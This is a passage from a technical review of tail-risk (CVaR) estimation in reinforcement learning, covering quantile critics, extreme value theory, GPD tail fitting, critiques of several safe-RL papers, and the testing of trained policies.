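An implicit network has similar but less strict limits, even though it has no fixed grid. When training samples eight random levels per transition, only 8% of updates include a level in the worst 1%. The standard network also encodes τ with 64 cosines, and even the fastest falls only from 1 to 0.98 as τ rises from 0 to 0.1%. Its predictions across the worst 0.1% will therefore tend to be nearly equal, even if the true quantiles there differ by a factor of ten. Drawing more training levels from the tail makes tail updates more frequent, but it doesn't make the encoding more sensitive to differences in τ there.

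### Sampling error and smoothing

More outputs do not create more data. For n independent outcomes, the variance of an estimated quantile with tail mass p is approximately

p(1 − p)/(n·f²)

where f is the probability density at the quantile. The numerator shrinks as p falls, but f² shrinks faster. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use this formula to argue that quantile regression is unreliable for rare, extreme returns. At the 99% quantile, a Gaussian with variance 1 has a density of 0.0267 and the Student-t from the table has 0.0103. The Student-t therefore needs (0.0267/0.0103)², or about 6.7 times, as many samples for the same precision. At the 99.9% quantile it needs about 46 times as many.

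For a power-law tail with index a, the density at the quantile x is ap/x, and the relative standard error of the quantile estimate is about 1/(a√k), where k = np is the number of outcomes in the tail. With an index of 3 and ten tail outcomes, the error is about 11%. The same ten outcomes gave a standard error of about 20% for CVaR, because CVaR also depends on how far losses go beyond the quantile. Replaying a stored crash does not increase k, because it adds no new outcomes.

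Most implementations also smooth the pinball loss. The quantile Huber loss applies the same unequal weights to the Huber loss, with a cutoff κ that is usually 1. For errors smaller than κ, this is an unequally weighted squared error, whose minimiser, called an expectile, lies closer to the mean than the quantile of the same level. If returns are Gaussian with a standard deviation much smaller than κ, the output labelled 99% settles 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 95.7% quantile, instead of 2.33. Designers can cause this without noticing when they scale rewards down to stabilise training. The shift is small when outcomes are spread much more widely than κ. For the risky action, smoothing lowers the bottom output of a 32-quantile critic from 10 to 9.4.

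### The CVaR policy gradient

Instead of reading CVaR from a critic, an agent can adjust its policy directly. It runs n episodes, finds the empirical quantile q of their returns at level p, and changes the policy parameters in the direction

1/(pn) × sum over episodes with R ≤ q of (R − q) × Σ ∇ log π(a|s)

R is the return of an episode, and the inner sum runs over its steps. Moving the parameters along ∇ log π(a|s) makes the chosen action more likely. In the worst episodes R − q is negative, so the update makes their actions less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below q.

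The agent discards all other episodes. With 20 episodes and p = 10%, it uses at most two, and at p = 1% it runs 100 episodes for each one it uses. Successful episodes never reinforce the actions that led to them, a problem known as "blindness to success".

Sometimes even the worst episodes contribute nothing to the gradient. Twenty tries of the risky action have an 82% chance of producing no crash, and then every return equals q and the gradient is zero. The same happens early in training on a maze, when many episodes hit the time limit and share the same lowest return. With very heavy tails, the gradient estimate can instead have infinite variance. This happens when the tail index of the bad returns is 2 or below, because the shortfall R − q has the same index.

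### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, keep the CVaR gradient and add a quantile gradient that uses every episode. CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to p, so maximising that average also maximises CVaR. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the total return can be broken into a correct recursion over steps, so each step can provide a learning signal.

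The method trains a critic that estimates quantiles of the return from each state. At the start of each episode, it draws a quantile level between 0 and p and sets the target return z to the critic's quantile at that level. After a reward r, the target becomes (z − r)/γ, and the new level is the one at which the critic's quantile for the new state reaches that target. For example, if the target is −20, the reward is −1 and γ is 1, the new target is −19. If −19 is the 30% quantile for the new state, the level becomes 30%.

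An action's score is the current level minus the probability that the reward plus the discounted return from the next state falls below the current quantile. At a level of 10%, an action after which only 4% of predicted outcomes fall below that quantile scores +0.06 and becomes more likely. If 25% fall below it, the action scores −0.15. Good steps in successful episodes therefore contribute to the update, and an enormous loss cannot dominate it. The policy's only input is the state, so it cannot represent strategies that depend on how much of a budget is left.

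Luo and Delage tested the method on three tasks that each offer a noisy option with no advantage in risk beyond a shorter path or equal pay. They ran ten random seeds, with 20 episodes per update:

- In a maze with p = 10%, the short route crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly settled on the long, safe route. A rival that caps high returns also reached the goal, but in some runs it did not take the safe route.
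- In a lunar landing task with p = 20%, touching down on the right half adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. Only the new method came close to landing on the left every time, and it had the best CVaR.
- In a pole-balancing task with p = 20%, the plain gradient avoided the noisy region but learned slowly. Two rivals learned fast and did not avoid it. The new method did both.

This is good evidence that the extra gradient speeds up learning when the tail is a tenth or a fifth of all episodes. However, all the noise was Gaussian and large enough to show up in almost any batch, so the tests do not cover rare crashes. It is also unknown whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting policy. Luo and Delage point out that its weight can decay to zero during training, in which case the method has the same convergence properties as the ordinary CVaR gradient.

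### Enforcing a limit on CVaR

WCSAC and similar methods enforce a limit on the CVaR of a safety cost by training the policy to maximise reward minus λ times the CVaR. They adjust the multiplier λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (CVaR − limit))

The penalty grows while the CVaR is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. If the CVaR is the critic's estimate, a critic that underestimates risk keeps the penalty low. This seems to have happened to the Gaussian version of WCSAC on the harder robot tasks.

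*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), a February preprint, describes an algorithm that computes conditional value at risk (CVaR) from the recorded costs of recent episodes. These costs are free of critic error, but they can only reflect accidents that have already happened. The algorithm still uses an implicit quantile critic to estimate the CVaR of each action when training the policy. Its three pairs of reward critics use Langevin optimisation, which adds random noise to every parameter update so that the critics stay different from one another.

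The researchers compared the algorithm with five others on ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds. Its mean cost was below the limit on all ten tasks and was the lowest, or tied for the lowest, on seven. On four of those seven it also had the highest reward. In a driving simulator, every algorithm exceeded the much stricter limit of 0.1, though this one had the lowest cost.

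These results are weaker evidence about tail risk than they appear to be. The algorithm limits the average of the worst 50% of costs, a range too broad to isolate the tail. If costs above the median are exponentially distributed, a policy can meet that constraint exactly and still exceed the limit in 18% of episodes. Four of the five comparison algorithms limit only the mean, so the lower mean cost is partly due to a stricter constraint. The results table reports mean costs but no tail costs. On the Hopper task, the mean is 12.5 with a reported spread of 23.4 across seeds. Because costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large among five seeds means that at least one of them averaged more than 45.

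Keswani and colleagues also prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√p, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. The error can equal this bound. For the risky action, a critic that predicts 10 at every level has δ = 50, so at p = 1% the bound is 500, and the true CVaR is 500 lower than predicted. The researchers infer from the low training loss in their experiments that δ stayed small. That inference is unsafe because a critic can miss the crash entirely and still have a loss close to the minimum. Averaged over all levels, the pinball loss for the risky action is 2.500 for the critic that always predicts 10 and 2.475 for a perfect one.

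Keswani and colleagues' most useful finding for quantile critics comes from an ablation on three speed-limited running tasks, in which they trained the cost critic with the same noisy optimiser as the reward critics. On the Walker task, returns became more volatile and the agent no longer kept costs consistently safe late in training. On HalfCheetah, costs oscillated more and converged more slowly. They conclude that the noise made the CVaR estimates inaccurate, and they train the cost critic with a conventional optimiser instead. They show training curves and do not compare the estimates with the true CVaR, but their explanation is plausible. An output at the 99% level depends on large corrections from one outcome in a hundred, and added noise can easily obscure them.

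### A wind farm that curtails its output

*Every minute counts* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, October 2026) applied a quantile critic to a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm sells its forecast output in advance and settles the difference between forecast and actual output every 15 minutes at an "imbalance price". When the grid has too much power, this price can be negative, so a farm producing more than planned pays for the surplus and saves money by cutting back. The farm is big enough to affect the price, so if it cuts too much, the price turns positive and it pays for the shortfall instead. The paper calls this an overshoot.

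The controller sets the farm's power every minute. Its critic has 32 quantiles and a smoothing cutoff of 1. The researchers trained five seeds for 200,000 episodes of 15 minutes in a simulator built on 18 months of real data, and tested them on data from the following six months. They then trained each controller for another 50,000 episodes to improve its CVaR at p = 5% or p = 1%.

Without control, the farm paid an average of €3.22 per installed megawatt in each settlement period. A simple price rule common in the industry reduced this to €1.47. The quantile controller trained on the mean earned €0.12, and an otherwise similar controller with an ordinary critic earned €0.02. The two risk-averse versions earned €0.07 and €0.09.

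CVaR training did not significantly change overall tail risk, but it did change the controllers' behaviour. At p = 5%, they spent 11% less time curtailing and overshoots fell by 16%. At p = 1%, the reductions were 15% and 27%. The effect varied greatly between seeds, with reductions of up to 50% where the original controller had overshot most and little change elsewhere.

Bruninx and colleagues attribute the unchanged tail largely to forecast errors. When the wind is weaker than forecast and the price is positive, the farm owes money whatever the controller does, because the controller can only reduce output. The critic's coarse resolution may also have contributed. If its 32 quantile levels are the usual midpoints, the worst 5% of outcomes covers one and a half of its outputs and the worst 1% covers less than one. The controller trained at 1% would then in effect have been improving a single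 quantile, at the 1.6% level. A shortage of data is less likely to be the cause, since the 18 months contain about 52,000 settlement periods, more than 500 of them in the worst 1%.

### When a quantile critic is enough

The accuracy of a CVaR estimate depends more on the number of quantile levels inside the tail than on the total. With ten midpoint levels in the worst fraction p, the estimate for a power-law loss with index 3 is about 4% too low, which is usually acceptable. With an index of 1.5, it is 22% too low. Ten levels in the worst 10% require 100 evenly spaced quantiles, and ten in the worst 1% require 1,000. Placing most of the levels in the tail needs fewer quantiles, provided that the designer weights each output by the probability it represents when calculating the mean.

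A quantile critic is a reasonable choice when p is 5% or more, the tail index is well above 2, and the data include at least a hundred independent outcomes in the tail. It suits returns with several clusters or strong skew, which a Gaussian critic misrepresents. If individual steps have a very small probability of disaster, the critic should also learn from complete returns.

For smaller p, the critic can still have quantile levels in the tail, but the data contain only one or two outcomes there, and no loss function can recover the tail's shape from so few. A fitted tail model, such as the generalised Pareto distribution that Somavaji NS and colleagues attach to the end of a quantile critic, uses the few hundred largest losses to estimate rarer ones. This works only if the rare losses continue the pattern of the more common ones. The risky action's ordinary returns are all exactly 10, and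 no curve fitted to them would predict a crash at −490. For such hazards, the designer has to produce crashes in a simulator and supply their real-world probability separately.

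## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

At a tail mass of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 losses contains about one loss from the tail, so averaging the tail losses gives a very unreliable estimate. A designer can instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, to fit a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) to the largest 5 or 10% of losses and extend the fitted curve to rarer ones.

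### The threshold theorem

Choose a threshold u and consider only the losses above it. The excess of such a loss is Y = X − u. Under a GPD, the excess is larger than y with probability

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how large typical excesses are, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A negative ξ gives a bounded tail, in which no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

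In the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the GPD's scale is chosen to suit each threshold u. As u rises towards the largest possible loss, or towards infinity if there is none, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the excesses and the GPD shrinks to zero. This holds if the distribution of the maximum of many independent losses, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape, such as the Gumbel. Gaussian, exponential, Student-t and uniform distributions all meet this condition.

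The GPD approximation fails for the risky action with the 1% crash, because for any threshold just below 490 every excess has the same value, and no GPD puts all its probability on one value.

Even where the condition holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy at any particular threshold. It also limits only the absolute gap in probability, which is a weak guarantee far out in the tail. If 10% of losses exceed the threshold and p is 0.1%, only the largest 1% of the excesses matter for the CVaR, and a gap of 0.01 could be as large as their total probability.

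The table shows how well the approximation works for two distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The GPDs are fitted by matching the exact mean and variance of the excesses, so their columns contain no sampling error.

| CVaR at p = 0.1% | True value | Gaussian formula | GPD fitted above the worst 10% | GPD fitted above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss | 3.37 | 3.37 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
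| Student-t loss, 3 degrees of freedom | 8.90 | 3.37 | 8.99 | 7.39 |

With the threshold at the worst 10%, the GPD estimate is within about 2% of the true value in both cases. Lowering the threshold to the mean makes both estimates almost a fifth too low. For the Gaussian loss, this second fit also implies that losses can't exceed 2.92 standard deviations, although a Gaussian exceeds this about once in 570 draws.

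### From a threshold to a CVaR

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, set out the usual procedure: choose a threshold, subtract it from the losses above it, fit a GPD to these excesses, and put the fitted values into a formula for CVaR. The simplest fit matches the mean m and variance S² of the excesses:

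ξ = (S² − m²)/(2S²)

σ = m(S² + m²)/(2S²)

Suppose 10% of losses exceed 20, and their excesses have a mean of 10 and a variance of 150. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to this mean and variance gives a shape of ξ = 50/300 = 0.167 and a scale of σ = 10 × 250/300 = 8.33. The tail index is 1/ξ = 6.

To find the VaR, let s be the fraction of losses above the threshold divided by p. For p = 0.1%, s is 100, and

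VaR = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1) = 20 + 50 × 1.154 = 77.7

Losses beyond the VaR again have GPD excesses, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(VaR − u), which is 17.95 here. The mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so these losses exceed the VaR by 21.5 on average. The CVaR is therefore about 99. In one formula,

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

When ξ is zero, the CVaR is u + σ(1 + ln s). Dodson's *Extreme Value Theory* gives equivalent formulas that also cover negative ξ. The CVaR is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the threshold u must be below the VaR.

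The next table keeps the threshold and the mean excess fixed and changes only the variance.

| Variance of the excesses | Shape ξ | CVaR, p = 1% | CVaR, p = 0.1% | CVaR, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | −0.167 | 49 | 62 | 71 |
| 100 | 0 | 53 | 76 | 99 |
| 150 | 0.167 | 58 | 99 | 160 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 61 | 116 | 215 |

At p = 1% the estimates differ by a quarter, and at 0.01% by a factor of three. Extrapolating that far requires a precise shape estimate, which samples of ordinary size don't provide. If a designer has 1,000 losses, 100 of them excesses, the moment estimate of the shape has a standard error of about 0.17 even when the GPD with shape 0.167 is exactly right. That error is as large as the shape itself, and the shape estimates in the rows for variances of 100 and 200 both lie within one standard error of 0.167.

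The fitted curve may be no more precise than a plain average. With 10,000 losses from this distribution, the average of the ten worst has a standard error of 10.8. Fitting the curve by moments gives 10.7. Maximum likelihood gives 8.2, which the plain average would need about 70% more data to match. The gain is larger with heavier tails. For a Pareto loss with tail index 3, maximum likelihood reduces the relative error from about 20% to 13%. When p is so small that the sample contains no tail losses, the plain average cannot be computed and the fitted curve gives the only estimate.

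### Where to put the threshold

A low threshold may include losses from the body of the distribution, which a GPD does not describe, while a high threshold leaves too few excesses to fit. The traditional solution is to repeat the fit at many thresholds and look for a range where the estimates are stable. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) plot the fitted shape and the 99.9% quantile, with confidence intervals, as the number of excesses falls from 500 to a few dozen.

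Nobody can inspect such a plot at every training step, so Davar and colleagues automate the choice of threshold. Their algorithm tries twenty thresholds between the 79% and 98% quantiles. At each one it runs an Anderson–Darling test, which measures how poorly the fitted curve matches the data, with extra weight on the ends. It then looks for the lowest threshold above which the fits are acceptable. If none passes, it uses the plain average of the worst losses. A pass at a high threshold is weak evidence, because almost any smooth curve will fit 20 excesses out of 1,000 losses.

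Another approach is to accept a low threshold and correct for the bias. Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, derive an expression for the GPD approximation error and a correction for the fitted parameters. They prove that the resulting CVaR estimate is asymptotically unbiased. The correction lets the designer use more of the data, which makes the estimates more stable.

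The losses should also come from one unchanging distribution, though independence is less essential. In a set of slides, Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) apply the same method to dependent series whose overall distribution stays fixed. Extremes in such series often cluster, so they contain less information than independent extremes would. Data from an agent in training are harder to handle because each policy update changes the distribution of losses.

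### Infinite variance, counts and bounded costs

Fitting by moments requires the excesses to have a finite variance, which means ξ below 0.5. The estimate, ξ = 1/2 − m²/(2S²), is below 0.5 for any data, so it can't be used to check this condition. Suppose the true shape is 0.667, for a tail index of 1.5, and σ is 1. As the sample grows, the sample variance grows without limit and the estimated shape approaches 0.5. The estimated CVaR at s = 100 approaches 57 above the threshold, whereas the true CVaR is 95 above it. Maximum likelihood does not have this problem. Even when the variance is finite, the usual standard error of the moment estimate exists only for ξ below 0.25, because it depends on the fourth moment.

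Many safety benchmarks assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, so total costs are whole numbers if there is no discounting. A GPD is continuous, and when the counts are small, the fit can depend on where the threshold sits between two whole numbers. Suppose the cost is at least k with probability 0.5^k. Excesses over a threshold of 3 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. A GPD with that mean and variance has a shape of −0.5, which implies that no cost can exceed 9. Moving the threshold to 3.99 selects the same episodes, but the mean excess falls to 1.01 and the shape becomes 0.24, which implies a power-law tail. A threshold of 3.5 gives −0.06, close to the exponential shape of 0 that fits the overall decline. The problem fades when typical excesses are much larger than 1.

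The GPD can model bounded costs, since it has an upper limit when its shape parameter is negative. But the fitted limit is only an estimate, and the true limit is often known from the rules of the task. In the worked example with variance 150, the curve assigns some probability to losses above 100. If no loss can exceed 100, cutting the curve off there lowers the CVaR from 99 to 91.

### Fitting the tail to a critic's own predictions

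The extreme-valued actor-critic of Somavaji NS and colleagues adds a GPD to a quantile critic. It treats rewards as losses, so the dangerous tail is the upper one. For each state and action, extra outputs give the shape and scale of the GPD, which models the values above the critic's 96% quantile. In each training target, 96% of the samples come from the critic's quantiles for the next state, and 4% come from the GPD, shifted to start at the 96% quantile. The critic learns from these targets with the usual quantile loss.

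The algorithm fits the GPD by maximum likelihood to the critic's own predicted quantiles above the 96% level. The critic in turn learns from the GPD, and actual experience enters only through one-step rewards and transitions. The fit can smooth a noisy tail and extend it beyond the highest quantile, but it cannot restore an event that the critic has missed. For example, if the critic predicts a return of 10 at every quantile level for the risky action, every excess is zero and the GPD adds no crash.

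Somavaji NS and colleagues argue that a GPD tail reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates, and Gao and colleagues repeat the argument for their algorithm, EVO. With a threshold at the 96% quantile, their formulas imply a 33-fold reduction at the 99% quantile. But the formulas use the same sample size, N, for both methods, although only 0.04N of N losses exceed the threshold. Correcting this leaves a 1.3-fold reduction, which comes from treating the 96% quantile as known. If the designer has to estimate that quantile from the same data, the method in the proof is the ordinary sample quantile, and the reduction disappears. Fitting two parameters to all the excesses at once can reduce variance, as the worked example showed for maximum likelihood, but neither proof analyses that approach.

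In the main experiments, each step on which a simulated robot exceeded a limit on speed or body angle had a 5% chance of incurring a penalty of 30 or 50. The table shows the percentage of steps beyond the limit, averaged over five trained agents. The comparison algorithms used quantile critics without a GPD.

| Task | With GPD tail | Three quantile algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17 to 41% |
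| Hopper | 3.7% | 11 to 56% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15 to 20% |

These differences are large, and the agents also did better in two navigation tasks with hazard zones. Their advantage on CVaR at p = 5% was less clear. On HalfCheetah, the new method scored 157 and the best alternative 148, each with a standard deviation of about 11. On Walker2d, the new method's mean reward was 173, compared with 588 for the highest-scoring alternative.

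The penalties are also not as rare as the paper's title suggests. An agent that spends 100 steps beyond the limit has a 99% chance of at least one penalty. With a penalty of 50, each such step reduces the reward by 2.5 on average, so even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to slow down.

Two further results cast doubt on the CVaR scores. When Somavaji NS and colleagues lowered the threshold from 96% to 90% on HalfCheetah, the agent broke the limit on 35% of steps instead of 2.9%, yet its CVaR improved from 157 to 184. On the same task, with penalties drawn from a half-normal distribution, the GPD agent broke the limit least often but had the worst CVaR of the four algorithms, though its CVaR was second best on Hopper. The paper's formula for CVaR averages the critic's own quantiles, so the score may reflect the critic's predictions more than the agent's actual outcomes.

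The paper does compare predictions with actual returns. On Hopper, the average distance between predicted and observed quantiles was 0.64 for the GPD critic and between 29 and 87 for the other critics. This is encouraging, but a small average distance is weak evidence of accuracy in the tail. Each critic also predicted the returns of its own policy, and returns are easier to predict when a policy rarely incurs penalties.

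### The same idea in option hedging

*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar critic to manage a bank's option portfolio. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price. Clients' orders arrive at random, and each day the agent decides how much of the portfolio's gamma to remove by trading another option. Gamma measures how quickly the portfolio's exposure to the stock price changes as that price moves. Trading reduces risk but costs 1% of the option's price.

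The critic replaces the worst 5% of each target distribution with a GPD, which it again fits to its own predicted quantiles. With 100 quantiles, the fit would use only five of them. Malekzadeh and colleagues restrict the GPD's shape parameter to between 0 and 1, so the tail is always a power law with a finite mean. In their simulation, though, stock prices follow geometric Brownian motion, a standard model without jumps. None of the portfolio's losses has a power-law tail, so the restriction builds in extra caution.

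With an annual stock volatility of 50%, an agent that used the GPD and was trained to limit CVaR at p = 1% had a 1% VaR of 13.0, compared with 14.6 for the same method without the GPD. At p = 5%, the 5% VaR was 9.7 with the GPD and 10.7 without it. The average result with the GPD was slightly better at p = 5% and slightly worse at p = 1%. The ordinary quantile agent did a little better at volatilities of 10% and 40%. Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute this to using the same 5% tail at every volatility and expect that tuning it for each one would help. They had already chosen 5% from four candidates by its performance on several test scenarios, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

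The gains might also come from how the loss function weights the samples. As printed, it adds the average loss on the GPD samples to the average loss on the ordinary samples, so the two groups have equal weight even though the GPD represents only 5% of outcomes. If the code does the same, only the worst tenth of the GPD samples fall below the critic's 5% quantile, which makes it the 0.5% quantile of the target. The agent would then be far more cautious than its setting suggests, regardless of the curve used to model the tail. A fair test would give the ordinary quantile critic the same extra weight on its worst samples.

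### Fitting the tail to complete episodes

Davar and colleagues avoid the circular fit by using the total costs of complete episodes. Their peaks-over-threshold policy gradient, POTPG, runs a batch of episodes, fits a GPD to the largest totals and calculates the CVaR. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, runs another batch with the same random seed and threshold, and recalculates the CVaR. The change in CVaR divided by the change in the parameter gives the slope. POTPG repeats this for every parameter, so a policy with 10,000 parameters would need 10,001 batches for each update. The method therefore suits only very small policies.

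The first test had a single parameter and losses that followed a GPD exactly, with shapes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each update used 2,000 losses at p = 0.2%, so the plain average depended on about four of them. Over 50 runs, the parameter approached its best value faster with POTPG, and the advantage grew with the shape. This is the most favourable case for POTPG, because the GPD is the correct family at every threshold. The shared seed also makes the task easier for both methods, because the parameter only rescales the losses. If both batches use the same random draws, even one loss is enough to tell which direction is better.

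The second test is more realistic. The agent has sold an option and rebalances a hedging portfolio every week for half a year, and its one parameter is the fraction of gamma to remove. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several fractions and found that a fraction of about 0.60 gave the lowest CVaR at p = 0.1%. Across 100 training runs, POTPG ended closer to this value than the plain average did. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths per update than with 10,000, as expected, because 1,000 paths contain only about one loss in the 0.1% tail. Neither method converged to the best value, which Davar and colleagues attribute to finite-sample bias.

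Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extend the method to neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They use the moment formulas, which are smooth functions of the losses, so automatic differentiation can calculate the gradient for every parameter in one pass. They prove that this is the exact gradient of the estimated CVaR while the threshold stays fixed and no loss crosses it. The gradient does not account for how a new policy would change the choice of threshold. They also prove that the estimate converges to the true CVaR if the excesses follow a GPD exactly and have finite variance.

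The algorithm also restricts the shape to between 0 and 0.5. Because of the lower limit, it models bounded tails as exponential, which is usually cautious. The moment estimate is always below 0.5, so the upper limit has no effect, and neither does the rule that rejects thresholds with a shape above 0.99.

In the main experiment, the stock price starts at 100 and the agent has sold an option to buy the stock at 140 after 63 trading days. The price occasionally jumps, usually upwards, and the agent can then lose heavily. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two otherwise identical networks to minimise CVaR at p = 0.1%, one with the GPD estimate and one with the plain average. Over four training runs, the GPD version improved faster and varied less in roughly the first 15 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the two had similar CVaR on validation data.

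They then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of outcomes with the highest option payoffs. A positive hedging error is a loss.

| Hedging error | Plain average | GPD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Selected extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Selected extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

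The reduction from 17.49 to 10.03 is large, and the GPD policies also did better on the selected paths when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000. But it is not a reduction in CVaR, because the paths were selected by the option's payoff, whereas CVaR averages each policy's own worst errors, which may occur on other paths. A policy that holds more stock loses less when the price jumps up and more when it falls. Since the two versions had similar validation CVaR, the GPD may have changed which outcomes cause the agent's large losses without reducing overall tail risk. The researchers warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in unconditional risk.

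The two sets of paths are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the ordinary paths should belong to the extreme group, and about five of those should have an error above 49.22 under the plain-average policy. But the largest error on any ordinary path was only 50.09. If the same policy produced both sets of results, the probability of a maximum that low would be about 1%.

The experiment also shows that choosing a threshold can be difficult. A jump occurs on about 2.5% of paths, but the candidate thresholds run from the 80% to the 99% quantile. At the lower thresholds, most excesses come from ordinary price movements, which provide no information about the size of a jump. If the test rejects every threshold, the algorithm trains on the plain average instead, and the two methods become identical.

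### Old data and changed costs in EVO

Gao and colleagues' EVO algorithm maximises reward while limiting a high quantile of the total cost. It takes the mean cost as its threshold, fits a GPD to the costs above it, and requires the mean plus a chosen GPD quantile to stay below the limit. The GPD quantile acts as a safety margin, so if the limit is 25 and the quantile is 8, the policy has to keep its mean cost below 17. EVO also replays transitions with extreme rewards or costs more often.

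A threshold at the mean is far lower than the theorem requires. If costs are exponential, 37% of episodes have costs above the mean, and the first table showed errors of almost a fifth for two symmetric distributions. For tasks where extreme costs are close to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues suggest enlarging the differences between them with a nonlinear transformation before fitting.

The algorithm needs few extreme episodes. With 20 samples per fit, it kept costs below the limit and outperformed the alternatives, and on one task 10 samples were enough. Fitting took about eight seconds of a nearly 12-hour training run. But with so few samples, the fit can't reliably distinguish a bounded tail from a power law. For a true shape parameter of 0.2, the large-sample standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.27 with 20 excesses and 0.38 with 10. The good results suggest that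 a rough margin is enough on these tasks.

To get more samples, EVO reuses costs from earlier policies. It multiplies each old cost by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This preserves the mean cost of a single decision, but not the distribution. Suppose one action costs 100 and another costs 0. The old policy chose the first action half the time, and the new one chooses it 10% of the time. The ratio for that action is 0.2, so the adjusted data contain a cost of 20 half the time. The mean is correctly 10, but the true distribution has a cost of 100 in 10% of cases. The true CVaR at p = 10% is therefore 100, while the adjusted data give 20.

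Importance weighting can also create a tail where none exists. Suppose every action has a cost of exactly 10, and the current policy and the policy that collected the data both choose actions from normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation. The weighted costs then follow a lognormal distribution, and 1% of them exceed 62. The distortion is small when the two policies are similar and grows as the stored data get older.

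The correct method leaves each cost unchanged and uses the ratio as a weight, so an episode with a ratio of 0.2 counts as a fifth of an episode. For the total cost of an episode, the weight has to be the product of the ratios for every step, which can vary enormously over hundreds of steps. Gao and colleagues show that the fitted GPD varies more without the old samples, but the steadier fit with them is not necessarily more accurate.

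The experiments used six random seeds and 10 million steps per run. EVO's average cost soon fell below the limit of 25 and stayed there. Its reward was comparable to that of CPO, which constrains only the mean cost and exceeded the limit on one of the navigation tasks. When the researchers replaced the GPD margin with a constant one, the agent still met the limit but earned less reward, which supports using a margin that adapts during training.

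The claim of "zero constraint violations" refers to average costs in these plots, and individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Likewise, the supporting theorem guarantees only that the new policy's expected cost stays below the limit if the margin is larger than the worst error a policy update can cause. Any margin that large would have the same guarantee, whether or not it came from a GPD.

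### Hazards that are missing from the data

In the worked example, the fitted curve gives a CVaR of 99 at p = 0.1%. Suppose a separate fault, such as a failed brake, also causes a loss of 500 in one episode out of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no such fault. In that case, the excesses look exactly as before, the GPD passes every test of fit, and the estimate is still 99. But brake failures make up half of the worst 0.1% of episodes. The other half are the worst ordinary losses, which average 115, so the true CVaR is about 308.

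A higher threshold or a better fitting method would not help. If the sample contains one failure, a single GPD fits badly in a different way, because one curve has to describe losses from two unrelated causes. The designer can instead fit the GPD only to ordinary losses and add the fault as a separate outcome. The result depends heavily on the fault's probability, which might come from maintenance records or engineering tests. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 episodes instead of once in 2,000, the CVaR is about 141.

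## Testing the tail of a trained policy

A critic's CVaR and a fitted tail are predictions. To check them, a designer can stop training, run the policy for many complete episodes and record each episode's return. A few hundred episodes give a usable estimate for the worst 10%. For failures that occur once in 100,000 episodes, the designer needs methods that make the failures more common during testing or extrapolate from milder cases. These methods can miss a whole type of failure.

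### The basic test

The designer freezes the policy and runs it on new episodes. The starting conditions and the way the policy chooses actions should match those expected in use, for example without the random exploration of training. The designer records the undiscounted total reward and total cost of each episode. The report should give the mean return, the mean cost and the CVaR of the cost, each with a confidence interval. It should include the return because a policy may have low costs without doing its task, as when a robot avoids accidents by never moving.

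The designer then repeats the procedure for several training runs that differ only in their random seed, because the same algorithm may produce a safe policy in one run and a dangerous one in the next. The designer computes CVaR separately for each policy, since the worst tenth of a pooled set of episodes may all come from one bad policy. Three safe policies out of three are weak evidence that the algorithm is reliable, because an algorithm that produces a safe policy only 37% of the time would pass this test one time in twenty. A designer who picks the policy with the best result also has to test it again on new episodes, because the choice favours lucky results.

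### Why a critic's CVaR is a different number

A distributional safety critic predicts the CVaR of the discounted cost that follows one action in one state, while the test measures the CVaR of the undiscounted cost of a whole episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the two as related but not interchangeable.

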